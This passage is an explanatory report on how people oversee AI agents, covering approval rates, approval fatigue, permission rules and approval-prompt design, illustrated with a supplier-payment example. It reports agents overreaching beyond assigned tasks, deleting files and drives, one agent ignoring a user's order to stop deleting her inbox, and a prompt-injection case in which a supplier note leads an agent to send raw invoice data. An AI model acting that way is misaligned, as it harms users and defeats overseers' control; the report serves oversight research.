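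Too many links can make checking impractical. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, put questions about consumer products to three AI search services and got an average of about 42 citations per answer from Gemini, 22 from Perplexity and 6 or 7 from SearchGPT. At one minute per citation, checking an average Gemini answer would take about 42 minutes. Readers won't spend that long, so the designer has to decide which links they see first. A payment screen, for example, should start with the documents that could change the amount.

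### Choosing what to show

This table applies the main options to the supplier payment. Nobody has compared them all in one experiment, so the second and third columns include some inferences from the studies above.

| Design | How it could help | Main weakness | In the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted passage beside the claim | Saves the reviewer from searching | May omit a qualification | The discount clause appears beside the proposed amount |
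| Preview on hover | Makes a quick look almost free | May replace a fuller look | Hovering over the total shows that line of the invoice |
| Link to the exact page | Saves time for people who open it | Does nothing for those who don't | The link opens the contract at the pricing clause |
| Stated assumptions | Can reveal what the agent left out | The agent may omit the one that matters | "Assumes that no discount applies" |
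| "Not found" notice | Shows where a check is most needed | Reviewers may ignore it if it appears too often | "Supplier contract: not opened" |
| Answering before seeing the advice | Makes the reviewer think independently | Slow, and people may still switch to a wrong answer | The reviewer enters the amount due before seeing $48,200 |

Quoted passages and exact links work best together, because a quote alone can leave out part of the evidence, as many did in Zhang and colleagues' clinical test. A link from the quote to the highlighted passage in the source lets a reviewer read what comes before and after it. Highlighting uncertain claims could draw attention to those that most need this check, if reviewers can open a source beside them.

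Assumptions and "not found" notices are the most promising options for catching the $48,200 mistake, because they are the only ones in the table that alert the reviewer to a document the agent didn't use. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies praised the assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. One said that only the list of requirements and assumptions showed this, while the other displays suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any".

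The agent shouldn't be the only check on what is missing. If it hasn't identified the contract as relevant, it won't report that it failed to open it. A company can have ordinary software compare the list of documents it uses to audit for omissions with the log of files the agent opened, so that the notice doesn't depend on the agent's account. The notice should also distinguish a contract in which the agent found no mention of discounts from one it never opened, because the reviewer needs to handle them differently.

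The gain can be large even if the omission is rare. Suppose 1% of payments to suppliers with discounts contain this error, at $2,410 each, and a reviewer who sees the contract clause beside the invoice total catches it 80% of the time. The comparison is then worth about $19 per payment (1% × $2,410 × 0.8), which justifies $3 of the reviewer's time. On an $80 invoice with the same discount, the possible loss is $4 and the comparison is worth about three cents. Reviewers should skip the comparison for invoices that small, and the company should let software do the subtraction.

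Asking reviewers to work out the amount before they see the agent's answer is too slow to do for every payment, because they have to repeat most of the agent's work. It makes more sense for large or unusual payments, and only if the reviewer has the contract as well as the invoice. A reviewer who has just calculated $45,790 from both documents has a good reason to question the agent's proposal to pay $48,200. With only the invoice, the reviewer would also enter $48,200, and the agent's matching answer would look like confirmation.

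## Interpret an approval rate

A reviewer can ignore a source link but must answer an approval prompt, so a team that uses prompts can always calculate an approval rate, the share of proposed actions that people approve. The best-known figure is for Claude Code, a programming agent that traditionally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. The company links this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, it reported a rate of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* and described a rate that high as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

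Both articles promote a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic check, so Anthropic had a reason to present prompts as failing. Anthropic also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, even someone who checked every prompt carefully would approve nearly all of them.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong. One reviewer reads everything and rejects 90% of the wrong payments and 5% of the correct ones. Another reads nothing and rejects 6.7% of payments at random.

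| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments approved | 2 of 20 (10%) | About 19 of 20 (93.3%) |
| Correct payments approved | 931 of 980 (95%) | About 914 of 980 (93.3%) |
| All payments approved | 933 of 1,000 (93.3%) | 933 of 1,000 (93.3%) |

The approval rate is the same, but the second reviewer lets through more than nine times as many wrong payments. In general,

A = b × u + (1 − b) × g

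Here A is the approval rate, b is the share of proposals that are wrong, u is the unsafe approval rate (the share of wrong proposals that people approve), and g is the share of correct proposals that they approve. A log gives only A. When errors are rare, A depends almost entirely on g. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a reviewer who went from catching every error to catching none would raise A by only two percentage points.

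A better reviewer can also have a higher approval rate. Someone who rejects the same 18 wrong payments as the careful reviewer, but only 12 correct ones, approves 97%. So a rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people have stopped reading, that they reject fewer correct payments, or that the agent has improved.

If people reject fewer proposals than are wrong, their approval rate proves that they approved some wrong ones. For example, if 10% of payments are wrong and reviewers approve 97% of all payments, they have rejected at most 30% of the wrong ones, so their unsafe approval rate is at least 70%. In general, the unsafe approval rate u is at least 1 − r/b, where r is the share of proposals they reject and b is the share that are wrong. A team can estimate b by having somebody recheck a random sample of all proposals, both approved and rejected.

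Anthropic has not published b for Claude Code's prompts. When it first tested the automatic check, it had only 52 real examples of the agent overstepping its instructions. It explained that each example requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session, which suggests that such actions are rare. If fewer than 3% of prompts are for dangerous actions, users could approve 97% of prompts and still reject every dangerous one.

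They almost certainly don't. A research vendor working for Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. This is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97% approval rate, because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous and could count how many testers approved it.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a particular action. Users may read plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject them. A developer can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

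### Why people stop reading prompts

Psychologists call it habituation when a response weakens as a stimulus repeats. It differs from complacency, which comes from trusting the automation. A reviewer who seriously doubts an agent may still barely notice its 40th prompt of the day.

Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, tested whether the brain habituates to security warnings. They scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them 20 warnings and 20 ordinary software screens, six times each. Over the six viewings, activity kept falling in areas including those that process vision, and rose in regions associated with mind-wandering. Several areas responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but their responses to both faded at a similar rate. The study shows that the brain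 responds less to repeated warnings. It didn't test whether this leads people to approve dangerous actions, because participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience.

People also start paying less attention to repeated messages quickly. Kirwan and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it by members of the same team, that used eye-tracking, mouse movements and brain scans and found that people paid less attention after two or three exposures. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Each approval prompt contains a new action even though the box looks the same, so skimming it is less sensible than it would be for a message that never changed.

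People can respond to how a prompt looks. *When information security depends on font size* cites evidence that habituation carries over to warnings people have never seen, if these resemble familiar notifications. In the field experiment *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent, probably because the dialog then looked less like the agreements they were used to clicking through.

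Some warnings still work even when people see them repeatedly. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't establish that a connection is secure, so they heeded most of these warnings. But they continued past 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings, the figure behind the headline of WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013).

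Akhawe and Felt recognised that the 70.2% could mean either that people were ignoring valid warnings or that Chrome was showing them invalid ones. The 93% for Claude Code is ambiguous in the same way. The gap between the browsers suggests that design matters, although their users may also have differed. A later field experiment gives more direct evidence that design matters. A redesigned Chrome SSL warning, with visual cues that steered people towards the safe choice, raised the share who heeded it by nearly 30 percentage points.

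However, a team shouldn't expect its approval prompts to work as well as malware warnings. Most people rarely see a malware warning, while Anthropic estimates that developers using Claude Code face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day.

### Telling careful approval from rubber-stamping

Since habituation is likely but the approval rate can't detect it, a team needs other evidence, and the rejections in its log are a good place to start. In the example above, each reviewer rejects 67 payments. 18 of the careful reviewer's rejected payments (27%) really are wrong, compared with one or two (2%) of the random reviewer's. Rechecking 67 rejections takes far less work than rechecking 933 approvals, and it clearly distinguishes these two reviewers. It doesn't show how many errors a reviewer missed, and it can't be used to assess someone who never rejects anything.

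Approval rates are more informative when a team splits them by risk. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 payments are first payments to new suppliers, and these include ten of the 20 errors. The careful reviewer approves about 87% of payments to new suppliers and 94% of the rest, while the random reviewer approves 93% of each group. With only 100 risky payments, a seven-point gap could be partly luck, so the team may need several months of data.

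Developers say they adjust to risk. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 77% of the 107 said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But only 48% said they read requests carefully in general, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and others may have done so without noticing or admitting it.

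Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% said they do so often or very often, and 36% said the same for using the internet or connected tools. In all, 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review, as did 61% of the developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. A manager therefore can't assume that someone who carefully reconciles the accounts at the end of the month also reads each payment prompt.

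Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to help either. In the same survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. But this is a correlation, and people who take more risks may run into more problems.

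Decision time is harder to exaggerate than diligence. Böhme and Köpsell used it, along with whether people opened the online help, to distinguish considered responses from automatic ones. At four words a second, a 60-word prompt takes 15 seconds to read, so somebody who approves it in two seconds hasn't read it. A long decision time doesn't prove that anyone checked, though, and a fast approval may be reasonable for a familiar payment. The useful figure is the share of high-risk approvals made in less time than it takes to read the prompt and any evidence it depends on.

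The same measure can show whether attention fades during a session. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Such a decline would barely change the overall approval rate. If 2% of payments are wrong and a reviewer approves 10% of the wrong ones in the morning but 95% by late afternoon, the overall rate rises by only 1.7 points. A fall in the median decision time from 40 seconds to 3 would be much easier to see, provided the team compares similar payments.

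Later reversals show some of the errors that reviewers approved. In a finance department, these include refunds, recovered overpayments and corrected entries in the accounts. Reversals give only a minimum count of errors, because undiscovered mistakes don't get reversed. If the company never compares the $48,200 payment with the supplier's contract, its approval won't be counted as an error. To measure the unsafe approval rate itself, a team needs proposals that it already knows are wrong, such as seeded errors.

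### Actions that never reach a prompt

Many products let users answer a prompt with "always allow", which lets the agent take similar actions in future without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as the most common way to reduce interruptions and the worst for long-term security, because each click expands what the agent may do without review.

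It also distorts the approval rate. Suppose the careful reviewer sets up a rule that covers 600 routine payments, all of them correct, and the 67 rejections fall among the other 400. The approval rate drops from 93% to 83%, even though the reviewer is no more careful than before. If the rule were too broad and let through ten wrong payments, the approval rate wouldn't include them either. A team should therefore report the share of all actions that went ahead without a prompt, alongside the approval rate for the rest.

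For Claude Code, that share is probably large. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run almost anything, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. The 97% covers only the prompts that users still receive.

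Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may come from fatigue. For example, a tool might offer "always allow" after ten approvals in a row, when the user may have stopped reading the prompts after the third.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. One agent wiped an entire drive, and another deleted a user's home directory because it mishandled a single character. The paper found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, a setting often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. Some reports belong to both groups.

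So in about three-quarters of the cases where user review played a part, the problem included actions that no prompt had shown the user. An approval rate wouldn't include those actions.

Other prompts failed because they didn't tell users what they were approving. One asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. A user could read the whole prompt and still not know what the command would do. A payment prompt that shows only the invoice total has the same flaw. Before blaming reviewers for a high unsafe approval rate, a team should check whether the prompts contained any information that could have led them to refuse.

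We can't tell from these reports how often agents damage files, or whether auto-approval makes damage more likely, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The reports also come from people who noticed a problem and wrote about it, and 83 of them describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. But the counts show only that auto-approval contributed to the problems, and some users may instead have turned prompts off from the start to save time.

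### Experienced users: neglect or a change of method?

Fatigue alone doesn't seem to explain how people supervise agents, because experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. People with about ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns (the work it does between one user instruction and the next), compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

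Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Its later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), offers some indirect support. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction for people who seemed expert in their task, compared with five for novices, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. People who know the work best thus seem to let the agent do more on its own, which doesn't look like carelessness. However, a language model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and a session can succeed even if the agent does something unsafe.

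The interruptions may have causes other than closer attention. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by denying a request, but someone who auto-approves has to interrupt it, so a shift to auto-approval would raise interruptions even if people paid no more attention. A fair comparison would add denials and interruptions together for both groups. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input.

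People interrupt agents for mixed reasons too. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, which is clearly supervision. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

It's also unclear whether individuals change. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the start.

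Wu and colleagues' survey is evidence against the idea that people compensate for the autonomy they give agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. But the test of safeguards didn't cover how closely people watched the agent work, so the survey doesn't rule out Anthropic's explanation.

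Probably some experienced users now check the agent's work differently and others have stopped checking. Like the approval rate, the interruption rate can't distinguish the two groups, because nobody knows how many of the uninterrupted turns needed an interruption. To find out, a team could review the harmful actions it discovers in auto-approved sessions and count how many the user stopped before they took effect.

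Watching an agent and intervening works only if the user can stop a mistake early or undo it afterwards. Programmers can often test code and restore an earlier version. Even so, 40% of Zhong and colleagues' cases involved permanent loss, counting only those where it was known whether the user could recover. Anthropic cautions that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in finance than in software. A payment also leaves little time to intervene. A reviewer who notices the missing discount an hour after the agent has paid the $48,200 can interrupt the agent, but still has to ask the supplier for the $2,410 back.

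## Choose which actions need approval and what the prompt shows

An approval prompt can prevent a mistake only if it appears before the action and gives the reviewer a way to notice the problem. A team should decide when the agent must ask for approval before designing the prompt, because good design can't help if no prompt appears, and unnecessary prompts use up attention that reviewers need for the important ones.

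### Three ways to decide when the agent asks

An agent can ask for approval before every action, another AI model can pick out the actions that need a person's approval, or users can set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared all three approaches. The participants were 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry, and each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the tasks the assistant had been given, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, which Yan calls overreach.

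One group got a prompt for every action. In the second group, a language model compared each action with the task and either let it run or passed it to the participant. People in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

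| | Prompt for every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group with a prompt for everything, and the true gap is probably between 8 and 32 points. They also blocked about 14 points less than the model-screening group, but that gap is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Almost all required actions went ahead in all three groups, and people felt about equally in control in each.

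The 53.9% figure understates how well the screening model did. The model passed all seven overreach actions to a person, along with three required ones, and people then approved nearly half of the overreach. If the software had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the three required actions. The result is also evidence against the idea that people judge each prompt better when they get fewer of them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people refuse more, although a session this short leaves little time for fatigue to build up.

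### Why people's own rules blocked less

Of the 140 rules people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Almost half of the group chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until a prompt appears, which makes it less cautious than it looks. People approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw in these prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

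The experiment can't show why these people approved so much. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions. Some also contradicted their earlier answers. Before the task, everyone answered questions such as whether an assistant should look through their financial accounts unasked. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the matching action, and in 24 of those they approved it.

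These are the approvals for three of the actions that involved money or financial data:

| Action beyond the task | Prompt for every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

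The last column overstates the difference because it covers only people whose rule was "ask". Of the 35 people in the rules group, ten had banned access to private data, so they never saw a prompt about bank transactions, and two had allowed it. Among all 35, the assistant read the transactions for 17 (49%), compared with 35% in the group prompted for every action, so the gap is 13 points instead of 30. Over all seven actions, 60% of the overreach went ahead in the rules group and 40% in the every-action group. These figures are better to quote because they include everyone.

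Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was the smallest. The extra recruitment doesn't seem to have caused the result. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the every-action group, though the rules group had only 16 members.

A bigger limitation is that no real money or data was at stake. Overreach is also not always harmful. 88% of the people who got a prompt for everything let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many travellers would be glad of the call. It is harder to excuse an employee who approves an agent's unrequested purchase with company money.

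### Decide more in advance

"Never" rules worked as intended, blocking all 31 overreach actions they covered, but they also blocked 11 required actions. For private data, "never" would have stopped the two overreach actions without blocking anything useful. Most people still chose "ask", probably because they couldn't know what the assistant might need later in the day. A finance department is better placed to set these rules because it knows what its accounts agent has to do.

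Wu and colleagues suggest three levels, in which low-risk actions run automatically, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. For example, an accounts agent could open invoices and draft payments freely, but it would need approval to release money and could never change a supplier's bank details. The company would then ask for approval only where a person has something to judge.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting these levels by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends asking a person to review anything that is new or that the system is unsure about. That seems right for payments, since a small first payment to an unknown supplier may deserve more attention than a large monthly rent payment. Both recommendations fit Yan's finding that a broad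 category such as "spend money" mixes actions people want with actions they don't, though the recommendations are not themselves experimental results.

The Singapore Consensus also allows a company to relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. The proof should come from rechecking a sample of payments against the contracts, not from a long run of approvals.

Approval rules also have to avoid creating more requests than reviewers have time to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Without such a limit, reviewers will probably keep up by reading less.

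*READY or Not* (2026) describes a way to choose between rules. A company runs the agent on representative cases, picks the cheapest rule that keeps errors within its limit, then tests that rule unchanged on new cases. This test checks whether the rule works beyond the cases used to choose it. The method needs a realistic estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If the company assumes they catch everything, any rule with enough prompts will look safe.

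Software must enforce the approval rule, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A payment system that blocks any payment without a recorded approval works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

Turning a plain-language rule into software is also hard. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort software tools into categories from their names and descriptions, then simulated "never" rules. The sorting errors let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped. A company with a few dozen payment functions can avoid most of this risk by having a person sort them.

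### Plan, step, batch or result

A rule such as "ask before paying" doesn't specify what the reviewer approves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that products ask people to approve plans, individual actions, changes to files and requests for wider access. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of its finished code.

Approving a plan is attractive because one decision can cover many actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well this works with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and some could do neither.

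One task was to make two currency trades, a purchase of €10,000 and a sale of $5,000. The agent could take only one action per step, but its plan put both trades in a single step, so one of them would never happen. About 84% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it to give the right outcome. The task never succeeded for them, and it succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time for people who could edit the plan. But in a task to set an alarm, where the plan was correct, people who could edit it ended up with the right alarm less often than people who couldn't.

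He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the steps helps more consistently than involving them in the plan, but the evidence for this is thin. Step-by-step control clearly helped in only one of the six tasks, planning a trip to Japan, where it raised success from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan. Across all six tasks, these people succeeded 53% of the time with control over the steps and 54% without it. In a task to repay $12,000 of credit card debt, they succeeded 72% of the time with control and 78% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

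The experiment gives better evidence that a good plan doesn't guarantee a good result. Even with a perfect plan, the agent got 235 of 717 tasks wrong (33%). In about half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. Newer agents make fewer such mistakes, but a person who approves a plan still hasn't seen the details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a later action. For example, a person might approve the plan "Pay the supplier the amount due", and the agent might then enter the wrong amount.

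Experienced users sometimes treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) for this shortcut. The study interviewed 17 experienced developers, who oversaw agents by restricting them beforehand, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results.

Reviewing the plan could still catch the mistake in the $48,200 supplier payment. If the plan is "open the invoice, read the total, propose payment", a reviewer who knows that contracts set the prices can see that the agent will never open a contract. A single correction fixes the problem for every supplier. It makes sense to review the plan carefully when the company sets up the agent and again whenever the plan changes. Software should also interrupt the agent if it departs from the plan. *Babysitting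 AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that people oversee changes to the terms under which they have delegated work instead of approving every action.

A better tool for reviewing plans may not lead to more corrections. In *Waypoint* (2026), 16 people tried both a new tool for reviewing a coding agent's plans and the agent's ordinary plan mode. Fourteen spent longer on review with the new tool, though that includes time the agent spent revising. The group asked for 21 rounds of revision with each. The requests may have been better with the new tool, but the extra time alone doesn't show that people found more problems.

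Companies often pay suppliers in weekly runs, so a batch is a natural unit for approval. The Singapore Consensus lists batch review as one form of oversight, but none of these experiments tested it. A batch can show things that a prompt for one payment can't, such as two payments for the same invoice or a supplier whose price has jumped. But if 40 payments share one "approve all" button, a person can approve an error without seeing it. A safer design would list the routine payments in one table and require a separate decision for each unusual one.

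Reviewing the final result catches errors from any stage, but only helps if the company can still undo them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking for approval after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. A company can avoid this by having the agent produce a draft first. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and staged execution for this reason. If the agent prepares the weekly payment run on Tuesday and the bank releases it on Thursday, the reviewer can see the complete result while every payment is still reversible.

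| What the person approves | What it can reveal | What it can miss | In the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A missing step or document | A wrong amount or account | The plan never opens the contract |
| Single action | A wrong detail in that action | Duplicates and patterns | The amount and account, before money moves |
| Batch | Duplicates and unusual items | One error among many items | The agent proposes the same invoice twice |
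| Final result | An error from any stage | Nothing in principle, but it may be too late | The draft run shows every payment before release |

For supplier payments, the best combination is probably a single review of the plan, a weekly batch approval for routine payments and a separate prompt for each risky one.

### How often to check a long task

A long task also raises the question of how many steps the agent should take between checks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a problem of saving time. They watched eight people supervise agents. In most cases, the person looked at the result, searched the earlier steps for the first mistake, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid everything after the mistake.

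Errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Frequent checks limit how much work the agent has to redo, but each one takes time. For any possible next checkpoint, the model calculates

expected time to finish = time for the check + P(no error since the last check) × time to finish from here + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × (time to find, correct and redo the error + time to finish from step *m* − 1)

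The sum covers every step since the last check. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checkpoints that make the total smallest. In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, the algorithm put a check after almost every step when the agent got 70% or fewer of its steps right. When the agent got 99% right, the algorithm left only the check at the end.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With the model's checkpoints, people finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.5% faster than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants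 preferred the intermediate checks.

These savings come from runs in which the agent always made a mistake. With an agent that rarely errs, many more checks would find nothing, so the average saving would be smaller and could become a loss. The experiment compared the schedule only with a single check at the end. In simulations, the model's schedule did slightly better than the best schedule with randomly placed checks.

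The model's main weakness for payments is that it counts only time. It assumes that the agent can fix any wrong step by redoing it, but a company can't fix a payment to a fraudster that way. If a very reliable agent takes 16 steps to make a payment and sends the money in the last one, the model might put its only check after the money has gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding financial loss to the calculation and requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A finance team could use the model to schedule checks during the preparation, but should always put one just before the payment.

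### What the prompt shows

Once the team knows when the agent will ask for approval, it can work on what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's restriction.

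Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. Each person used one of four prompts. The plain prompt briefly described the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth prompt, which Hossain and colleagues call a Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but showed how they were connected. It showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send this file to the auditor. It also highlighted the two log entries that supported this, which reviewers could open. It didn't label the action a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the action with the instructions themselves.

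| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. The linked statement's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment for differences such as the type of task, but this is uncertain, because the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The saving of about five seconds per decision is slightly firmer evidence for the linked statement, because the plausible range for the time saved just excludes zero.

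Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The linked statement worked no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

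More informative prompts can also make reviewers slower and more likely to reject good payments. Suppose a team handles 1,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong, and its reviewers behave like the people in this experiment. With the plain prompt, they would approve 11 wrong payments and reject about 82 good ones. With the linked statement, they would approve about five wrong payments and reject about 139 good ones. The company would stop six more errors, but it would delay 57 more good payments and spend almost five more hours on review. At $500 per error, it would save $3,000, which is probably worth the delays and extra review time, but the savings wouldn't be worth it for $80 invoices.

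Real reviewers may behave differently, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and unsafe requests are much rarer at work. As reviewers got used to the prompts, they would probably approve more requests, both safe and unsafe. The participants were also unpaid volunteers from social media, with only 20 people for each prompt.

The linked statement needs software that records where each file came from, which Hossain and colleagues also tested. They ran two agents through 240 tasks that contained an attack. With automatic approval, 110 runs ended in an unauthorised action. When the software blocked everything it recognised as a violation or couldn't assess, 13 did. The agents also completed fewer harmless tasks with blocking, 206 out of 240 instead of 214. Like Yan's screening model, the software did well on the part of the job it could decide, so it makes sense to let it block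 clear violations and give reviewers the cases it can't settle, with a note of what is missing.

### The supplier payment prompt, rewritten

Here is a weak prompt for the $48,200 payment:

> **Approve payment?** The agent wants to pay the supplier $48,200. This matches the attached invoice. Options: Allow, Deny, Always allow.

Everything in it is true, but it gives the reviewer no reason to refuse, and the sentence about the invoice makes the amount look already verified. The strong version follows the four principles behind Hossain and colleagues' design, which are to repeat the user's instructions, show the exact action, state its combined consequence and link every claim to evidence.

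| Part of the prompt | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay suppliers the amount due under their contracts." |
| Action | Send $48,200 to the supplier's account on file, ending 3071. The company cannot recall the money. |
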